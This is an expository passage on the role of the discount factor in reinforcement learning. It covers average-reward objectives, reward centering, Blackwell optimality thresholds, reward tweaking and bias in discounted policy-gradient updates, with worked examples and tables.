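For the machine above, the scores are 0.5/0.1 = 5 and 0.6/0.1 = 6, which are also the averages of the two values in each row. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the same for all policies, so changing γ rescales the scores without changing their order. The same is true of any other discount weights with a finite sum. Hyperbolic weights don't qualify, because their sum is infinite.

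In the two-loop example at γ = 0.8, the averages of 0.2 per step for left and 0.4 for right give scores of 0.2/0.2 = 1 and 0.4/0.2 = 2. We can check this by listing the values of the five states that each policy passes through:

| Steps since leaving state 0 | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.49 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 1.90 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 2.38 |
| 4 | 1.19 | 2.97 |
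| Average | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Going right is twice as good on average, but Q-learning goes left because it chooses in state 0, where left has a value of 1.49 and right 1.22. The average also includes the higher-valued states that the agent reaches by going right, where it spends four fifths of its time.

Q-learning and its close relative Sarsa don't maximize the long-run average of discounted values, so γ can drop out of that objective and still change what they do. Naik and colleagues accept that γ would be only a tuning parameter in an algorithm that estimated discounted values and then maximized their long-run average.

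### Does the objection hold?

A simple reply to the partial-order argument is to fix the probabilities of the starting states and take the expected discounted value at the start. This gives every policy a single number, so we can rank them all. Dewanto and Gallagher give this as the usual objective of discounted policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters directly. The title of the 2019 paper, which says that discounted reinforcement learning is not an optimization problem, is therefore too strong if read literally.

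Naik and colleagues reject this option because it gives "undue importance to the early part of an agent's lifetime". In a continuing task, the agent may never return to its starting states, and later states may be very different. The best policy can also depend on the starting state. If the machine with the coarse controller starts in A, always x beats always y by 5.5 to 5.4, but if it starts in B, always y beats always x by 6.6 to 4.5. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) also criticizes discounting for this sensitivity to the starting state.

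Their answer is convincing for a designer whose evaluation discount is 1, since such a designer has no reason to favour the first hundred steps. It is much weaker against a designer with a real time preference. But even that designer has a problem when the agent can represent only some policies. Suppose the machine starts in A and the designer installs always x. One step later, the machine is equally likely to be in A or B. Averaged over those two states, always x is worth 5 and always y is worth 6, so the designer now wants to switch policies, although γ is still 0.9. Exponential discounting normally prevents such reversals, but here the controller cannot carry out the plan the designer prefers, which is to do x once and y from then on.

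Another reply is to raise γ towards 1. The policy that is optimal under discounting also has the highest average reward once γ is above a level called the Blackwell threshold. Naik and colleagues object that this threshold depends on the environment and is hard to estimate, and that most algorithms become less stable as γ approaches 1.

### What average reward leaves out

The average reward ignores everything an agent earns in a finite time, as Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) point out in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*. A policy that loses a million in its first year and then earns 1 per step ties with a policy that earns 1 per step from the beginning. In 1969, Arthur Veinott proposed a series of finer criteria that can break such ties. The first compares policies with the same average by how much they gain or lose relative to that average along the way.

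Average reward can be useless in tasks that end. If we treat the end of an episode as a state where the agent stays forever and earns nothing, every policy has an average reward of 0. Dewanto and Gallagher instead restart the task after each episode. In their tests on two episodic environments, an average-reward learner with restarts reached the same performance faster than a learner that maximized the total reward per episode.

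Restarts can change the task, however. Suppose one policy earns 10 in 10 steps and another earns 20 in 30 steps. The second earns more per episode, but if each restart takes one more step, the first earns about 0.91 per step and the second only about 0.65. The conversion therefore suits a designer who wants the most reward in a given time, but not one who wants the most reward per episode.

Small changes in a policy can also cause large jumps in the average reward. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step while it stays on a ledge and nothing after it falls off. Its average reward is 1 if it never falls, but 0 if it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling at each step, because it will eventually fall. With γ = 0.99, the same change lowers the discounted value only from 100 to about 99. The agent that can fall still earns about 0.95 per step over the first 1,000 steps, so the discounted value is a better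 guide for a designer who plans to run it for that long. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that such jumps can make gradient-based learning inefficient, since it relies on small policy changes having small effects.

Unlike discounted methods, many average-reward algorithms also assume that the average reward is the same wherever the agent starts. This assumption fails if an early choice can lock the agent into one part of the environment for good. A common condition rules this out by requiring that every policy eventually keeps to a single set of states. Checking this condition is NP-hard even with a full description of the environment, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case.

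Dewanto and Gallagher still favour average reward for environments where the agent keeps returning to every state. Average reward has no γ to tune, and the same policy is best from every starting state. It also matches how researchers usually evaluate a trained agent, by its undiscounted rewards over runs of a fixed length.

### Learning without a discount factor

Average-reward algorithms keep their sums finite by subtracting something from each reward. They maintain an estimate R̄ of the average reward and learn from r − R̄. Rewards above and below the average tend to cancel, so the total can stay finite even if every step counts equally. For Q-learning, the target becomes

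r − R̄ + highest estimate in the next state

In the two-loop example, the best possible average reward is 0.4 per step. A trip around the left loop earns 1 − 5 × 0.4 = −1 relative to that average, and a trip around the right loop earns 2 − 5 × 0.4 = 0. The agent therefore goes right without anyone having to choose a discount factor.

In *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) adapted soft actor-critic (SAC) to the average-reward objective. SAC is a widely used algorithm in which one network chooses actions and another estimates their values. They tested their version on six simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with 20 runs per task. It learned faster than three earlier average-reward algorithms and ended with the best performance.

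Results on Swimmer, one of the robots, show why someone might want to get rid of γ. Ordinary SAC does badly on it at the default γ of 0.99. Adamczyk and colleagues found that SAC could solve the task with a carefully tuned γ, but small changes in γ greatly affected performance. They mainly compare their method with other average-reward methods, so their results don't show that average reward generally beats well-tuned discounting.

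Removing γ also meant that Adamczyk and colleagues had to choose another number, the penalty for a reset. Some of these robots can fall over, and the simulator then has to put them back in a starting position. To turn this into a continuing task, the designer penalizes the agent for each reset. Earlier work used a fixed penalty of 100, while Adamczyk and colleagues calculate one from the size of recent rewards. They describe the right choice as an open question.

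The penalty can greatly change behaviour. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) varied it for discounted algorithms in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*. When they raised it from 1 to 100 for SAC on the Humanoid robot, resets per 10,000 steps fell from about 215 to 2, while the average reward before penalties fell only from 7.64 to 7.61.

R̄ is also hard to estimate. Many algorithms update it with the temporal-difference error, which is the target minus the current estimate. If the agent stores its values in a table, this error equals the change in the estimate, apart from the step size. In a neural network, one update changes many estimates at once, so the two quantities can differ. Rojas and Lee (2026) show in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* that R̄ can then diverge, which they observed on the Atari game Breakout.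 Each update adds its mistake to R̄, which is then used to compute the next target.

Their remedy is to update R̄ using how far the network's estimates actually moved, which made R̄ more stable and improved early learning. The theory also has gaps. According to *Almost Sure Convergence of Differential Temporal Difference Learning* (2026), the earlier convergence proof for a leading average-reward method relied on a separate learning-rate schedule for each state, which practitioners don't use. The argument that discounted methods can do without such schedules does not carry over easily to average reward.

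### Reward centering

It is also possible to subtract the average and keep the discount factor. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) call this reward centering in their paper *Reward Centering*. They treat γ explicitly as a parameter of the algorithm and the average reward as the goal. The idea goes back to a result that David Blackwell published in 1962, which splits a discounted value into three parts:

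V(s) = average reward/(1 − γ) + differential value of s + error

The differential value is the expected sum of the rewards from s onwards, with the average reward subtracted from each. As γ approaches 1, the error vanishes, but the average-reward term grows very large. This term is the same in every state, so it cannot help the agent choose an action.

The example has three states in a loop. The step from A to B gives a reward of 3 and the other two steps give none, so the average reward is 1 per step.

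| State | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.99 | Centered value at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.07 | 101.01 | 1.01 |
| B | 8.97 | 98.99 | −1.01 |
| C | 9.96 | 99.99 | −0.01 |

At γ = 0.99, the values of A and B share an offset of 100, so a network with a 2% error can rank them in the wrong order. Centering subtracts the average reward from each reward, which removes this offset and makes a 2% error harmless.

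Naik and colleagues tested this with Q-learning on a queueing task. Jobs arrive one at a time, each with one of four priorities, and the agent accepts or rejects each job depending on how many servers are free. Accepting a job earns a reward of 1, 2, 4 or 8. The table shows the typical size of the learned values.

| γ | Without centering | With centering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 26.57 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 267.91 | 0.42 |
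| 0.999 | 1,434.47 | 0.51 |

The uncentered values should grow about tenfold with each row. The last one is only about half the expected size, so the estimates had probably not reached their true values by the end of training. Without centering, the agent's performance dropped when γ was close to 1, but with centering it did not drop, and for many settings it kept improving as γ increased to 1.

Centering is not suitable for tasks that end. If an agent receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal, subtracting the average of −1 turns every reward into 0, so reaching the goal sooner no longer improves the return. Centering also works less well if the estimate of the average is wrong, because an error of k shifts every value by k/(1 − γ). A simple running average can be wrong when the agent explores, since it measures the rewards of the exploratory behaviour rather than those of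 the policy the agent is trying to learn. Naik and colleagues therefore also update the average with the temporal-difference error. Rojas and Lee's alternative update improved this version on the Atari game Pong, although the usual update was stable there too.

Wan and colleagues tested centering at a larger scale, using four standard algorithms (DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO) on 15 continuing MuJoCo tasks. They first raised γ from 0.99 to 0.999 without centering and measured the final average reward. In a separate test, they compared rewards during training with and without centering. All percentages measure how far an agent outperforms random behaviour.

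| Algorithm | Humanoid, γ from 0.99 to 0.999 | Swimmer, γ from 0.99 to 0.999 | Average gain from centering, all 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | −75% | −89% | +51% |
| TD3 | −53% | +709% | +22% |
| SAC | −68% | +685% | +158% |
| PPO | −42% | +68% | +9% |

The Humanoid results are for the version that resets automatically when the robot falls. Results on most other tasks also got worse at 0.999. Results on Swimmer improved for three of the four algorithms, which is consistent with the trouble Adamczyk and colleagues had with it at 0.99. The average gain of 158% for SAC comes almost entirely from Swimmer, where centering improved the result by 2,273%. Without Swimmer, the average gain is about 7%.

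Wan and colleagues also added 100 to every reward. In a continuing task, this raises every policy's average reward by the same amount, so it should make no difference to the agent. Without centering, performance collapsed on most tasks, and several agents ended up worse than random. Centering made the algorithms insensitive to such shifts.

Researchers have begun to use centering for robots that learn without resets. *ReBound* (2026), a method for agile driving, includes it because the large common part of the values can destabilize learning when γ is close to 1. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) uses a simple form of centering, on the grounds that it can do as well as the version based on temporal-difference error. In tests by Wan and colleagues, a running average also helped but was less effective overall.

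When Naik and colleagues centered the rewards in their small tasks, γ mainly affected the speed of learning. Wan and colleagues found that on larger tasks, long-term performance still fell at high discount factors, though much less sharply than without centering. A designer who cares only about average reward may therefore still get a better agent by training with γ = 0.99 than with γ = 0.999.

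## When changing the discount factor changes the best policy

In the two-loop example, the best policy switches from left to right as γ rises past about 0.841, and does not change again. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every environment with finitely many states and actions has a value of γ above which the best policy stops changing. His abstract, reproduced in Celebratio Mathematica, treats the undiscounted problem as the limiting case of discounted problems as γ approaches 1.

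### Two definitions

A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal at every discount factor from some level up to, but not including, 1. The lowest such level can differ from policy to policy. The Blackwell threshold is a single level for the whole environment, above which every policy that is optimal at any one discount factor is also Blackwell-optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik introduced this threshold as the "Blackwell discount factor" and noted that researchers had often confused it with the level for an individual policy.

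In one example, an agent chooses once between three plans. Plan A gives a reward of 1 immediately. Plan B gives rewards of 0, then 6, then −8, so its value is 6γ − 8γ². Plan C gives rewards of 0, then 8/3, then −16/9.

| γ | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.46 | A |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.12 | 0.78 | B |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.96 | A |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 1 | A and C |
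| 0.9 | 1 | −1.08 | 0.96 | A |

Plan A is optimal at every γ from 0.5 upwards, but plan C ties with it at γ = 0.75. A program that solves the problem at that value may therefore return plan C, even though C's total reward without discounting is lower (0.89 against 1). This makes the Blackwell threshold 0.75 rather than 0.5.

Such ties occur only at isolated values of γ, so an exact solver will rarely encounter one. A program that learns from estimates can also misrank plans at nearby values. At γ = 0.74, plan C is worth 0.9998, and a tiny error is enough to make it look better than A.

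### Why the ranking eventually settles

For a fixed policy, the Bellman equation gives one linear equation per state. We can solve these equations using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so each state's value is one polynomial in γ divided by another. The values in the two-loop example, 1/(1 − γ⁵) and 2γ⁴/(1 − γ⁵), have this form.

The difference between the values of two policies is also a ratio of polynomials, and it is zero only where its numerator is zero. In the two-loop example the numerator is 2γ⁴ − 1, which is zero at γ ≈ 0.841. A polynomial has only finitely many zeros unless it is zero everywhere, so two policies can swap ranks only finitely many times. Some optimal policy always takes the same action in the same state, and there are only finitely many policies of this kind to compare. Their ranking therefore stays the same for all discount factors between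 some value below 1 and 1 itself.

There is no limit to the number of swaps before that. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that for any even number of chosen discount factors, there is an environment in which two policies swap ranks at exactly those values. This can mislead a designer who tests only a few discount factors. In the table, plan A is best at 0.2 and 0.6, but not at 0.4.

The argument can fail if there are infinitely many states. It also does not carry over directly to agents that maximize the entropic risk measure, according to *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (Pitera and Stettner, 2026), because the best discounted policy for such an agent usually changes over time and there are infinitely many policies of that kind. A weaker result holds if every action can lead from any state to any other. In that case, if γ is close enough to 1, applying the rule from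 some fixed step of the best discounted policy forever gives the best long-run average under the same attitude to risk.

### What the threshold means for γ as a preference

Above the Blackwell threshold, the value of γ cannot change what an exact optimizer does, except perhaps how it breaks ties between equally good policies. Suppose one designer sets γ = 0.9 in the two-loop example because a payment loses a tenth of its value with every step, and another chooses the same value only to keep the sums finite. Both agents go right, which is the policy each designer wanted.

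Below the threshold, the optimal policy can be one that a more patient designer would reject. γ then acts as a preference for early reward, whatever the designer intended. Not every change below the threshold changes the policy, however. In the two-loop example, the agent goes left at both γ = 0.3 and γ = 0.8.

These statements apply to programs that find the best policy. A neural network that cannot represent that policy, or that stops learning too early, can still behave differently at different discount factors above the threshold.

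A Blackwell-optimal policy always has the highest average reward, but a policy with the highest average reward may not be Blackwell optimal, because it can incur avoidable early losses that don't affect the average.

### How close to 1 the threshold can be

In 2023, Grand-Clément and Petrik derived a general limit on how close the threshold can be to 1. They assume that all rewards and probabilities are fractions with a common denominator. The discount factor at which two policies last swap rank is then a zero of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, and 1 is a zero of the same polynomial. A theorem from number theory gives a minimum distance between different zeros of such a polynomial, so the threshold must be at least that far from 1.

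Later papers greatly improved this limit. *Thresholds for Sensitive Optimality and Blackwell Optimality in Stochastic Games* (Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz, 2025) used theorems better suited to measuring the distance from 1. *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, October 2026) showed that comparing policies that differ in a single state is enough, which leads to much simpler polynomials. It also corrected one of the three methods in the 2025 paper, which relied on a theorem that lacked a necessary condition. Both papers cover certain two-player games as well as ordinary Markov decision processes.

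Let n be the number of states, W the largest reward in absolute value (with whole-number rewards) and M the common denominator of the probabilities. The 2026 result is

1/(1 − threshold) ≤ 1 + 4 × W × M^(n−1) × B

where B is the largest binomial coefficient for n + 1 items, which is 252 for nine states. The left-hand side is the effective horizon at the threshold. The table applies each limit to the two-loop example and to any nine-state environment whose rewards lie between −2 and 2 and whose probabilities are multiples of 1/10.

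| | Two loops (deterministic) | Nine states, probabilities in tenths (stochastic) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit from Grand-Clément and Petrik | 6 × 10^131 steps | 6 × 10^454 steps |
| Limit from Gaubert and colleagues | 2.3 million steps | 2 × 10^26 steps |
| Limit from Allamigeon and colleagues | 2,017 steps | 2 × 10^11 steps |
| Actual horizon at the threshold | 6.3 steps | over 3 × 10^8 steps in the worst case |

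A designer who knew only the size of the two-loop problem could therefore choose γ = 0.9996 and be sure of getting the right policy. The last entry in the stochastic column comes from a ladder-like environment that Allamigeon and colleagues built to have a very high threshold.

At the bottom, the agent can wait, for a reward of 0, or try to climb, for a reward of −3. Each of the eight steps up succeeds with probability 1/10, and a failure sends the agent back to the bottom. At the top it earns 1 per step forever. An attempt reaches the top with probability 1 in 100 million. The top is worth about 1/(1 − γ), which is also the effective horizon in steps, so an attempt is worthwhile only if that horizon is longer than about 300 million steps.

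Each extra state multiplies this number by ten. In stochastic environments, the effective horizon at the threshold can therefore grow exponentially with the number of states. Earlier hard examples also showed exponential growth, but their horizon only doubled with every three extra states. The new example matches the factor M^(n−1) in the upper limit, and the gap between the example and the limit is mainly the factor B.

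In deterministic environments with rewards of a fixed size, by contrast, the horizon at the threshold cannot grow faster than about exp(c√n log n), where c is a constant. In the worst examples that Allamigeon and colleagues found, it grows like exp(c(n log n)^(1/3)), with a different constant. Both expressions grow faster than any power of n but slower than an exponential in n.

In the deterministic examples, the agent chooses between staying put for zero reward and going around a loop with a fixed series of rewards. The loop's value is zero when the discount factor is a root of the polynomial whose coefficients are those rewards. The problem then becomes how close to 1 a root can be when the coefficients are small whole numbers.

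A designer who only wants the highest average reward can use a lower γ in deterministic environments. Gaubert and colleagues cite a 1996 result that an effective horizon of 8Wn³ steps is always enough for this. The more extreme deterministic thresholds come from comparing policies with equal averages. In the ladder example, by contrast, too low a γ can reduce even the average reward, since waiting averages 0 and climbing eventually leads to an average of 1.

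### How much a high threshold matters

No limit can depend on the number of states alone, because the rewards also matter. Suppose the right loop pays 1.001 instead of 2. The agent then prefers it only if 1.001γ⁴ > 1, so the threshold rises to about 0.99975, an effective horizon of 4,000 steps. But going left now loses only 0.1% of the average reward, which would matter to few designers.

If a designer accepts an average reward within ε of the best, a much lower discount factor γ can work. Gaubert and colleagues cite a result that a γ of at least 1 − ε/H is enough when the agent can travel between all the states that matter in the long run. H is the environment's diameter, which measures how long those trips take.

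The ladder does not satisfy this condition, because the agent cannot come back down from the top. With γ = 0.999999, the best policy is still to wait at the bottom forever. Whether that is a mistake depends on how long the designer plans to run the agent. Over a million steps, an agent that tries to climb will almost certainly lose millions in reward and never reach the top. Over ten billion steps, it will almost certainly earn far more than one that waits.

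### Why designers can rarely use the threshold

Calculating the threshold requires the environment's transition probabilities and rewards, which a learning agent usually doesn't know at first. The general limits take less information to calculate, but they often require a γ extremely close to 1.

Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that, given an exact description of the environment, even their enormous horizons still lead to a polynomial-time method, because linear programming can solve the discounted problem in a time that depends on the number of digits in 1 − γ. Other methods slow down much more. Value iteration needs about ten times as many sweeps at γ = 0.999 as at 0.99. For methods that learn from samples, Gaubert and colleagues cite complexity that grows with the cube of 1/(1 − γ), so the same increase in γ multiplies it by a thousand.

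Knowing the threshold does not solve the problem either, because the competing policies have almost equal values just above it. At γ = 0.842, always going right in the two-loop example is worth only about 0.5% more than always going left, although it earns twice as much reward per step. A learner that stops once its policy's value is within 1% of the best value could settle on either loop.

*Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* tested this with delayed Q-learning, which is guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy with high probability. The experimenters calculated the threshold exactly and chose a γ above it, but in all five runs the agent learned a policy that did not even have the highest average reward. With a γ about 0.015 above the threshold, all five runs found the Blackwell-optimal policy. The test environment was designed to be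 difficult, with a distracting early reward, so other tasks may need a smaller margin.

With neural networks, raising γ can make performance worse. In *Reward Tweaking*, Tessler and Mannor (2020) trained agents on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with discount factors from 0.9 to 1 and scored them by their undiscounted reward. Scores peaked at about 0.99 and fell on both sides. They attribute the lower scores below 0.99 to planning over too short a horizon, and those above it to noise that destabilizes learning. Their explanation fits the curve, but nobody has calculated the Blackwell threshold for Hopper, so we don't know whether 0.99 is above or below it.

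### When the agent can go around in circles

Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* that raising γ may not produce the policy with the highest total reward if the agent can return to earlier states. In their example, an agent receives a reward of −1 for moving from a first state to a second. It can then end the run with another reward of −1, or return to the first state with a reward of γ.

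An agent that ends the run gets a total reward of −2 and a discounted value of −1 − γ. An agent that keeps going around loses 1 − γ on every round trip, so its total reward falls without limit, but its discounted value is exactly −1, which is better. The best policy under discounting is therefore the worst possible policy by total reward, however close γ is to 1.

This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem because one of the rewards equals γ, so changing γ also changes the environment. If we fix that reward at 0.99, going around is best at γ = 0.99, but ending the run is best at any γ above about 0.9967. The example shows that no single discount factor is high enough for every environment, although any sufficiently high γ still works for any one of these environments with fixed rewards.

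Yin and colleagues also derive an upper bound on how much total reward an agent can lose by maximizing the discounted return. Two of the bound's three terms disappear if the agent learns its discounted values perfectly. The third is proportional to (1 − γ) times the length of the longest possible run, and more training does not reduce it. If an agent can circle forever, the longest run is infinite and the bound no longer limits the loss, though the agent may still do well.

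One of their remedies is to change the value that the algorithm assigns to the end of a run, which is usually 0. In the example, setting it to 2/γ raises the discounted value of ending the run from −1 − γ to −1 + γ, which is more than the −1 for going around. The right setting depends on the task. For deterministic tasks with the same reward r at every step, Yin and colleagues prove that discounted and total reward rank policies alike if the end value is below r/(1 − γ) for positive r, or above it for negative r. The usual 0 satisfies both conditions, so discounting doesn't change how policies rank in these tasks.

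For more complicated tasks, they adjust the rewards in the agent's stored experience so that runs with a higher total reward also have a higher discounted return. In their experiments, this made the algorithms less sensitive to γ and improved performance on tasks with long runs.

### Changing the reward to suit a low discount factor

Tessler and Mannor also keep γ low and change the reward. They start with a two-step task. Going left gives a reward of 0.5 at each step, and going right gives 0 and then 2. Going right has the higher total, but a discounting agent chooses it only if 2γ > 0.5 + 0.5γ, or γ > 1/3.

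Suppose the designer wants to use γ = 0.2. Dividing the reward at each step t by γ^t cancels the discounting, so the second reward becomes 10 on the right and 2.5 on the left. The discounted values are then 2 and 1, the same as the original totals. Tessler and Mannor prove that for any γ above 0, the reward can be modified so that the discounted totals rank all runs in the same order as the original undiscounted totals. In general, the modified reward has to depend on the time as well as the state. Dividing by γ^t is impractical for long tasks because at γ = 0.9 it multiplies a reward 100 steps away by more than 37,000.

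Their method, reward tweaking, learns a modified reward by comparing pieces of the agent's earlier runs. It adjusts the modified reward so that pieces with a higher undiscounted total also get a higher discounted return. The agent then trains on the modified reward, and its new runs provide more comparisons. Pitis's optimizing MDP also combines a chosen γ with rewards that make the right policy optimal, but you need the optimal utilities to construct it, while reward tweaking needs only the observed rewards.

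Tessler and Mannor tested the idea in a grid where each step gives a reward of −1, or −0.5 in a puddle, until the agent reaches a goal. The best total reward is −6.5. Below a γ of about 0.7, an ordinary agent prefers to stay in the puddle and gets −11. With a suitable modified reward, even an agent with a low γ heads for the goal, so judging its patience by its discount factor alone would be misleading.

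On Hopper, reward tweaking improved the undiscounted score at discount factors up to and including 0.99, but it did not fix the unstable learning at higher ones.

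## Discounting to reduce the variance of policy gradients

Tessler and Mannor blamed noise for the poor scores on Hopper at high discount factors. In policy gradient methods, we can calculate how much noise a discount factor removes and how much bias it adds.

### Credit for everything that follows

The policy is usually a neural network that turns a state into a probability for each action. After a run, the algorithm goes back over the steps and makes each action more likely in proportion to the rewards that followed it:

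update = sum over t of [ Gₜ × ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

Here Gₜ is the sum of the rewards from step t onwards, and ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) is the direction of parameter change that most quickly raises the log-probability of the action taken at step t.

We can derive this formula by starting with a single choice in which outcome x has probability q(x) and reward r(x). The expected reward is the sum of q(x)r(x), so its gradient is the sum of r(x)∇q(x). Multiplying and dividing by q(x) gives the expected value of r(x)∇q(x)/q(x), or r(x)∇log q(x). A program can estimate an expected value by trying actions and averaging, so it doesn't need to know the rules of the environment. Baxter and Bartlett (2001) trace the idea to the 1960s in *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation*. Ronald Williams, whose 1992 algorithm REINFORCE uses it, pointed out that the algorithm can ignore rewards from before an action, because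 the action cannot have influenced them.

The rewards after the action all count, however, including those that are due to later actions or luck. Suppose every reward contains independent random noise with variance σ². Variances of independent terms add up, so the undiscounted return over T steps has a variance of Tσ². Discounting multiplies the noise that arrives l steps later by γ^l, and its variance by γ^(2l). However long the run, the total variance then stays below

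σ²(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = σ²/(1 − γ²)

Discounting reduces variance but introduces bias. Suppose an action increases the reward by 1 immediately and reduces it by 3 two hundred steps later, so its true effect is −2. The table assumes runs of 1,000 steps and σ = 1. Its third column gives the approximate number of runs needed for a standard error of 0.5 when estimating the return after an action.

| γ | Variance of the return | Runs needed | Measured effect of the action |
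|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 21 | +1.00 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 200 | +0.60 |
| 0.999 | 433 | 1,730 | −1.46 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 4,000 | −2.00 |

At γ = 0.99, the algorithm needs one-twentieth as many runs, but it makes a harmful action more likely. More data does not correct this, because the average converges to +0.60.

### From a trace to generalized advantage estimation

Baxter and Bartlett used a discount factor in this way in 2001, with the average reward as the goal. Earlier unbiased methods relied on the environment returning to one particular state, and their noise grew with the time between visits. Baxter and Bartlett's algorithm, GPOMDP, instead keeps a trace z with one number per parameter. At every step it updates the trace,

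z ← βz + ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)

and multiplies it by the reward that follows. An action therefore gets credit for a reward l steps later with weight β^l. The factor β belongs to the estimator alone, and the paper uses a different letter for a discount factor in an objective.

They proved that the bias vanishes as β approaches 1. It is small if 1/(1 − β) exceeds the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps until the environment's state no longer depends on where it started. But the variance grows as β approaches 1, so the choice of β has to balance bias against variance. *Experiments with Infinite-Horizon, Policy-Gradient Estimation* (Baxter, Bartlett and Weaver, 2001) used these estimates to improve policies, first on a toy problem and then on more realistic ones.

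Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, also start from a problem without discounting, in this case maximizing the total reward of a run. They introduce γ later and describe it as a parameter that reduces variance but adds some bias.

Like soft actor-critic, their method is an actor-critic method: the actor is the policy network, and the critic estimates the discounted value V of each state. The critic helps to estimate an action's advantage, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. The simplest estimate is the one-step temporal-difference error:

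δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Generalized advantage estimation adds up these one-step estimates with a second parameter, λ, between 0 and 1:

advantage = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

At λ = 0, the estimate relies on the critic for everything after the first reward. At λ = 1, the critic's later estimates cancel, leaving the observed discounted return minus V(sₜ). This removes any bias from an inaccurate critic but brings back the noise of all the later rewards.

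The weights contain γ and λ only as a product, but γ also determines what the critic is trained to estimate. A λ below 1 therefore causes bias only if the critic is inaccurate, while a γ below 1 causes bias even with a perfect critic. For example, with a perfect critic and γ = 0.99, the estimated benefit of the action with the delayed cost of 3 is +0.60 for every λ, provided that the state records the coming cost.

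Schulman and colleagues analyze the bias from γ with a response function, which gives an action's effect on the expected reward l steps later. The bias is small if this effect fades within about 1/(1 − γ) steps. In their experiments, a simulated two-legged robot learned to walk best with γ between 0.99 and 0.995 and λ between 0.96 and 0.99. The robot acted every hundredth of a second, so these discount factors correspond to horizons of one to two seconds, although a run could last 20 seconds. A horizon this short seems reasonable for walking, where a bad step usually has consequences soon. For balancing a pole on a cart, the best ranges were 0.96 to 0.99 for γ and 0.92 to 0.99 for λ.

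### The missing weight

So far, γ has only reduced the weight of rewards that come long after an action. A designer who really wants to maximize the discounted return from the start of a run needs it in a second place as well. The exact gradient of that objective is

expected sum over t of [ γᵗ × Q(sₜ, aₜ) × ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

where Q(s,a) is the expected discounted return after action a in state s. The discounting inside Q covers the delay between an action and its rewards. The outer weight γᵗ covers the delay between the start of the run and the action. Most code leaves out the outer weight but keeps the discounted critic.

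| Weight on the update at step t | Discount factor in the critic | The update is the gradient of |
|---|---|---|
| γᵗ | γ | the discounted return |
| 1 | 1 | the undiscounted return |
| 1 | γ | in general, no function |

Dropping the weight makes a large difference in long runs. At γ = 0.99, the exact gradient weights an action at step 500 by 0.0066, while the common update weights it by 1.

*Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Thomas, 2014) showed that several published algorithms lacked the outer weight, including some described as giving unbiased estimates of the discounted gradient. In the paper's example, the state rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 whatever the agent does, and the agent receives a penalty equal to the squared difference between its action and the state. The policy has one parameter, the average action, which is the same in every state. Without discounting, the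 best value is about 0.5. At γ = 0.5 it is about 0.01, because almost all the weight is on the first few states. Algorithms with the outer weight found this lower value, while those without it stayed near 0.5.

Here the common update follows the undiscounted objective, because actions affect only the immediate reward, so the critic's discounting does no harm. Similarly, Thomas proved that in continuing tasks, the algorithms without the weight follow a gradient of the average reward if the policy does not influence how often the agent visits each state. But in most reinforcement learning problems, much of what the agent has to learn is how to influence future states.

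Thomas recommended restoring the weight only when maximizing the discounted return is essential. With a small γ, the weight soon shrinks the updates to almost nothing, so most of the data from each run has almost no effect.

### An update that is not a gradient

Nota and Thomas (2019) proved in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that the common update is not, in general, the gradient of any objective. Their proof uses an example with two decisions. In the first state, the agent either continues to the second state or ends the run. In the second state, it either collects a reward of 1 or gets nothing, and the run ends. Let p be the probability of continuing and q the probability of collecting the reward. Each depends on its own parameter, and p′ and q′ are their derivatives with respect to those parameters.

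The undiscounted return is pq and the discounted return is γpq. The common update consists of

- γp′q for the first parameter, because the reward is one step away from the first decision
- pq′ for the second parameter, because the second decision brings the reward immediately.

If these were the two slopes of one function, then by a standard theorem of calculus the first slope would change with the second parameter at the same rate as the second slope changes with the first. The rates are γp′q′ and p′q′, which are equal only at γ = 1, so no function has this update as its gradient when γ is below 1.

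An update can still be useful without being a gradient. Temporal-difference learning, the standard way to train a critic from one-step estimates, generally isn't one either, yet under suitable conditions it converges to a good answer. Nota and Thomas therefore also looked at where the common update leads. Their second example has one parameter, so the agent chooses the first action, A, with the same probability p in every state. These are the rewards:

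| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| First decision | +1 | −1 |
| Second decision, immediately | −2 | +2 |
| Second decision, one step later | +100 | −100 |

With γ = 0, the discounted return is the first reward, which averages 2p − 1. The undiscounted return averages 198p − 99. Both averages are highest if the agent always chooses A and lowest if it always chooses B.

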